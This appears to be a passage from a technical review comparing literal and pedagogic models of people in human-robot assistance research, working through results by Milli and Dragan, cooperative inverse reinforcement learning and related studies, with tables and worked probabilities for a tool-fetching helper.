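The approaches can be compared by what they assume and who tested them.

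| Approach | What it assumes about people | Who played with the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | They make mistakes like those in recorded games and act on what the AI seems to want | Simulated people, then 400 and 300 real people |
| Bansal and colleagues | They share known cognitive biases | Partners in Overcooked; no human participants mentioned |
| Yang and colleagues | They coordinate by three unspoken principles | Other programs and 24 real people |
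| Biswas and colleagues | They adapt to the helper, with limited reasoning about its reasoning | Adapting programs and 25 real people |

In all of these tests, the players could settle on an outcome together, so none matches the fetcher's problem. When paired with programs that adapt, Biswas and colleagues' helper committed to a recipe first in 80% of games, and its partner usually then followed. A fetcher can't lead like this, because the worker has to go to station A even if the fetcher brings the tool for B. Biswas and colleagues list hidden goals as future work.

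They did, however, test a version in which each partner could make only some of the recipes. Their helper learned to pick up one ingredient and watch how the partner responded before committing. A fetcher choosing between two toolboxes could likewise step towards one and see whether the worker reacts, but this would help only if workers watch the fetcher and know it is still guessing.

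## Should the helper assume that people are trying to be clear?

If a worker picks steps partly to inform the fetcher, each step says more about the goal than it would if the worker were simply walking there. A fetcher that knows this can decide sooner. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when a robot gets this assumption wrong. They define two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

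- A literal person simply pursues the goal.
- A literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the person is literal.
- A pedagogic person chooses actions that would inform a literal robot about the goal.
- A pedagogic robot infers the goal on the assumption that the person is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and watches someone walk to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed too. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both kinds of person keep to the pavement.

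Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the grass is as likely to be forbidden as not, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot raises the probability that the grass is forbidden from 0.50 to 0.67, because a person who was free to use the grass would still have taken the pavement half the time. A pedagogic robot raises it to 1, because a pedagogic person would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the person was literal and didn't care where they walked, the pedagogic robot is now certain of a prohibition that may not exist.

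The table shows each robot's average error. The error is the squared difference between the probability the robot gives to "forbidden" and the truth, which is 1 if "forbidden" is correct and 0 if it isn't.

| Person | Robot | Error if grass is allowed | Error if grass is forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
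| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both robots would make the same best guess after any walk and differ only in how confident they are. That difference matters when the robot can do something other than guess. If it asks whenever it is less than 90% sure, the literal robot will ask about the grass after seeing someone on the pavement, but the pedagogic robot never will.

### A proof in three steps

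The order of the pairs in the table is no accident. Milli and Dragan prove that it holds, allowing for ties, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U for that payoff, H₀ and H₁ for the literal and pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ for the robots that expect them. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

1. The pedagogic robot makes the best possible response to a pedagogic person, so the literal robot can't do better with that person.
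2. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal person does.
3. The literal robot makes the best possible response to a literal person, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that person.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the robot finds the best response to its model of the person. It requires less of the person, who may make any number of mistakes as long as trying to teach doesn't leave the team worse off than not trying. Even this weaker condition can fail when a worker takes a detour as a hint and the 2021 fetcher ignores it. The detour then only makes the route longer, so the second step of the proof doesn't hold.

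The ranking shows that the literal robot is the safer choice for a designer who wants to guard against the worst case, since both robots do worst with literal people and the literal robot does at least as well with them as the pedagogic robot. It doesn't show which robot does better on average, because that depends on how many people are pedagogic. In the grass example, expecting signals reduces the error by 0.056 with a pedagogic person and increases it by 0.083 with a literal one, so the pedagogic robot does better on average there if more than 60% of people are pedagogic.

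### The robots' guesses about real people

Milli and Dragan then gave both robots the paths that people had taken in the coloured-tile experiment from *Showing versus Doing*, and counted how often each robot correctly guessed which colours were safe. As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. However, this comparison changes both the person and the robot, and teachers' paths are more informative to begin with.

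More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one even with people who were trying to teach. The difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that literal robots are better at learning from teachers. But the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage with the people it was meant for. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Milli and Dragan used parameter values that Ho and colleagues had picked to match these demonstrations. A more serious limitation is that the participants believed they were teaching another person, and they might have taught a robot differently.

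When simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one. Real teachers must therefore depart from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some of them weren't teaching at all, so they checked which model described each participant better. The literal model fitted better for 89.7% of those who were only doing the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0% of those told to teach. The teaching group had about thirty people, so the true share for that group could be anywhere from about half to 85%.

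To see how much this matters, they simulated two kinds of mixture. In the first, 70% of simulated people followed the pedagogic model throughout and the rest followed the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In the second, each person switched between the models from one action to the next:

P(action) = α · P(action if pedagogic) + (1 − α) · P(action if literal).

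An α of 0.5 fitted the whole group best, but even 0.01 and 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. This is probably because a pure model assigns a probability close to zero to some of the actions people took, and a single such action makes the entire path fit badly. The pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time with α = 0.5 for everyone, but 90% of the time with a separate α for each person, so differences between people accounted for most of the loss in accuracy.

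This accounts for only part of the result. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one in the simulations, but it didn't with real people. Real teachers must differ from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more, and Milli and Dragan don't know what these differences are. Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot the mixture as its model of the person. The mixture described people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the tiles didn't improve.

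### Predicting actions is not the same as inferring goals

A better model of people's behaviour can fail to help, which seems odd, and Milli and Dragan show with a small example that it can even hurt. In a version of their example with stations, nine workers take a first step, three heading for station A and six for station B.

| | Left | Straight ahead | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers bound for A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
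| Workers bound for B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if bound for A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if bound for B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if bound for B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the workers exactly, while Model 2 has the habits of those bound for B the wrong way round. Model 1 therefore gives the nine steps a probability four times as high. But a fetcher has to reason in the other direction, from the step to the station. A step to the left or right settles the matter under both models, which leaves the three workers who went straight ahead. If the fetcher considers the stations equally likely beforehand, Model 1 gives each station a probability of 1/2 after such a step, so the probability it assigns to all three true goals is 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of 2/3, and its result is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or 0.148. (The paper prints an exponent of 3 instead of 2 in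 the last calculation, which would reverse the comparison.)

The example works only because the fetcher's starting point is off. Two thirds of these workers were going to B, not half. If the fetcher had started from 2/3, Model 1 would have scored 0.148 and Model 2 only 0.128, so the better predictor would have won. That weakens the example but not the general point, which follows from Bayes' rule:

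log P(action | goal) = log P(goal | action) + log P(action) − log P(goal).

The left side measures how well a model predicts actions when the goal is known. The first term on the right is what a helper needs. The second term measures how well the model predicts actions when the goal is unknown. A model can improve on the second term without getting better at telling goals apart, for instance by learning that people pause before they set off, whichever station they want.

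Two theoretical papers differ in emphasis on how much harm a wrong model of the person can do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, adversarially chosen errors in the model can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild errors can have very large effects. Choosing one of three or four stations is easier than recovering a whole reward function, so a fetcher should be less vulnerable to such errors than either paper suggests.

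### The case for expecting signals

The opposing argument starts from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in a paper of that name. It is a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The game specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, how those actions change the world, the possible goals and the probabilities of those goals at the start. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules require neither, because both receive more reward when the robot knows the goal.

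In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a literal robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person therefore gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. The same choice gives a higher total whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554.

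Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned from demonstrations on a grid, using 500 different reward settings. Demonstrations designed to teach gave better results than efficient ones on every measure. The robot never assumed that the person was teaching, so the results support teaching by people but don't show whether robots should expect it. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately reliable. A robot that expects perfection can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same best path.

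*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) changed the robot as well. In its simulated kitchen, a person wants soup but the robot believes the meal is salad. The person waits for a turn instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this and gets the meal wrong. A pedagogic robot sees the same action, reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and switches to soup.

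With four recipes and a rationality parameter of 5, a pedagogic person and robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal person and robot. With the parameter at 1, both pairs did badly, at 29% and 24%. These pairs are first and third in Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the figures don't cover cases where the robot is wrong about the person.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did simulate the mismatches. The table shows how often the pair made the right meal when the person sometimes made mistakes and the robot allowed for them.

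| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 97% | 75% |
| Literal person | 41% | 48% |

The order is again the one that Milli and Dragan would later prove. Compared with the literal robot, the pedagogic robot gained 22 percentage points with a pedagogic person and lost only seven or eight with a literal one, so it would do better on average if more than about a quarter of people were pedagogic. The robot's assumption about mistakes also mattered. A literal robot that expected a flawless person made the right meal with the error-prone pedagogic person 97% of the time, as often as the pedagogic robot did.

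### People who knew they were communicating

Malik and colleagues also tested both robots with 12 people, ten of whom had a technical background. They introduced the pedagogic robot as a "student" that expected teaching and the literal one as an "observer" that did not. The pedagogic robot did better overall, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better only when there were five possible recipes, and each participant tried that version only once with each robot.

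Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pedagogic robot, although the labels may have influenced them. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots. One had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with both. If people teach even an observer, a literal robot makes the wrong assumption about them. But these participants knew that both robots were trying to learn what they wanted.

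The clearest gains with real people come from a different activity, showing a computer what program to write by giving it examples. A literal system treats every program that fits the examples as equally likely, while a pedagogic system assumes that the user chose examples to distinguish the right program from the others. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* tested this in 2020 with 48 usable participants, who placed symbols on a grid until a robot could recreate a pattern. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) reports that people needed fewer examples with the pedagogic system.

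In *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023), people used examples to convey text patterns to two systems, called only the green robot and the blue robot so that the names didn't reveal which was better. They succeeded 93.75% of the time with a fast approximation of a pedagogic system and 65.63% of the time with a literal one. The gap is large, though the experiment was probably small, since the percentages would fit 30 and 21 successes out of 32. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) helps explain the gap. People had to give the literal system examples of what the pattern should not match, which they found hard to think of. They did just as well without such examples when they used the pedagogic system.

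All of these users only had to communicate, whereas a worker crossing a grid is trying to reach a destination. In two of the experiments, the users also saw the machine's latest guess after every example.

### When a literal robot can't be corrected

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) answer Milli and Dragan with an argument about control. In their example, two blocks are already in place. The person adds a third, and then the robot adds a fourth. Shape P needs both new blocks at the side, while shape Q needs one at the side and one on top.

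Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.20 for P, and a person who wants P puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted Q would have done the same half the time, so a literal robot raises the probability of P only to 0.33. It then puts its own block on top and completes Q. If the person had started with the top, the robot would have been certain of Q. The person therefore cannot get P built, however rational the robot believes them to be. In general, a starting probability b can rise to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is less than one half whenever b is below one third.

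A pedagogic robot avoids the problem. A person who wants Q can rule out P by putting the first block on top, and loses nothing by doing so. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean P. The person can then get either shape, whatever the robot believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this makes the robot easier to correct even if its model of people is inaccurate.

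That control helps only people who know about it. If 20% of people want P, the literal robot builds the right shape for 80% of people, whether or not they signal. The pedagogic robot is always right with people who signal, but it is right only 60% of the time with literal people, because half of those who want Q put their first block at the side. It therefore does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people signal.

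The convention also assumes that the person reasons extremely carefully, working out how a literal robot would respond to each block. If that robot almost always does what it thinks best, the person's choice of block hardly matters. If the starting probability is 0.20 and the robot's rationality parameter is 10, someone who wants P gains about 0.0025 points by signalling, when a correct block is worth one point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac get their result by letting the person's rationality grow without limit, and they tested it only in simulation.

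Live help also gives the literal robot more actions to learn from. On the small grid, a fetcher that starts with a probability of 0.20 for station B faces the same kind of problem, since every step towards B also suits A. But the worker keeps walking, and if workers bound for A choose a shortest route at random, the probability of B rises to 0.33 after one step to the right, 0.56 after two and 0.83 after three. If the fetcher can wait, the limit on what one action can convey delays it but doesn't lead it to bring the wrong tool.

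### Learning what kind of person it is

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) modelled how people build from recordings rather than choosing between the two assumptions. They recorded five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They then trained assistants to help simulated builders without being given the target house. In simulation, the assistants trained with near-perfect builders did worst, and those trained with models that combined imitation of the recordings with planning did best.

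Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human got 4.0. The experiment didn't compare a literal assistant with a pedagogic one. However, a model trained only on recordings of people building alone predicted the actions of people with a helper almost as well as a model trained on recordings of the latter (a loss of 2.15 against 2.06, where lower is better). This suggests that the five recorded builders didn't change their behaviour much for the helper's sake, though five people are too few to settle it.

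A helper could also estimate during the task what kind of partner it has. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that do something similar. A level-0 agent ignores its partner's reasoning, a level-1 agent expects a level-0 partner, and a level-2 agent expects a level-1 partner. The adaptive agent counts the wrong predictions made about its partner at each level and relies on the level with the fewest.

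In a game where two players score only by making different choices, two level-1 agents scored nothing because each expected the other to switch. The adaptive agent scored 70 to 75 points out of 75 with partners at every fixed level, but nothing with a copy of itself. A version that chose among the levels at random, favouring those with fewer errors, averaged about 68 with its own copy. All the partners were programs, and both players knew the goal, so the method would need changes before a fetcher could use it.

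The fetcher has an advantage because it knows the worker's goal at the end of each run and can look back at the route. Suppose it initially thinks a worker is equally likely to be literal or pedagogic. When bound for A, a pedagogic worker starts with a clear step up 95% of the time, and a literal one does so half the time. After one run that starts with a step up, the probability that the worker is pedagogic rises to 0.66. If the run starts with a step to the right instead, the probability falls to 0.09. A single unclear run is therefore strong evidence that the worker isn't signalling, but it takes three clear runs in a row to raise the probability that the worker is pedagogic to 0.87.

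### Workers who don't know that their steps matter

The share of pedagogic people needed to justify a pedagogic robot was 60% in the grass example, 50% with the blocks and about 26% in Malik and colleagues' kitchen. It varies with how bad each kind of mistake is, so no single figure will suit every helper. But workers who haven't heard that the fetcher is inferring their goal have no reason to signal it, so probably almost none of them are pedagogic. For them, the literal assumption is better on average as well as in the worst case. Some of their routes will still be clear by luck, so the share of clear runs in the 2021 experiment doesn't measure how many people were signalling.

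More workers can be expected to try to be clear once they know that the fetcher is inferring their goal from their actions. Explicitly asking them to be clear should raise the share who try, and letting them see the fetcher react over a few runs might too. Even then, a designer shouldn't assume that everyone complies, because about three in ten of the people asked to teach in the tile experiment looked more like people who were just doing the task.

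A helper that allows for a few signallers can pick up deliberate hints without reading much into ordinary steps. In the small grid, with each station equally likely and λ = 1, a purely literal helper would raise the probability of station B to 0.62 after a first step either right or down. Suppose one worker in five is pedagogic. These workers always go up first when bound for A. When bound for B, they go right 70% of the time and hint with a step down the other 30%. A helper that knows this would put B at 0.67 after a step right and 0.74 after a step down. A helper that assumed everybody was pedagogic would be certain of B after either step.
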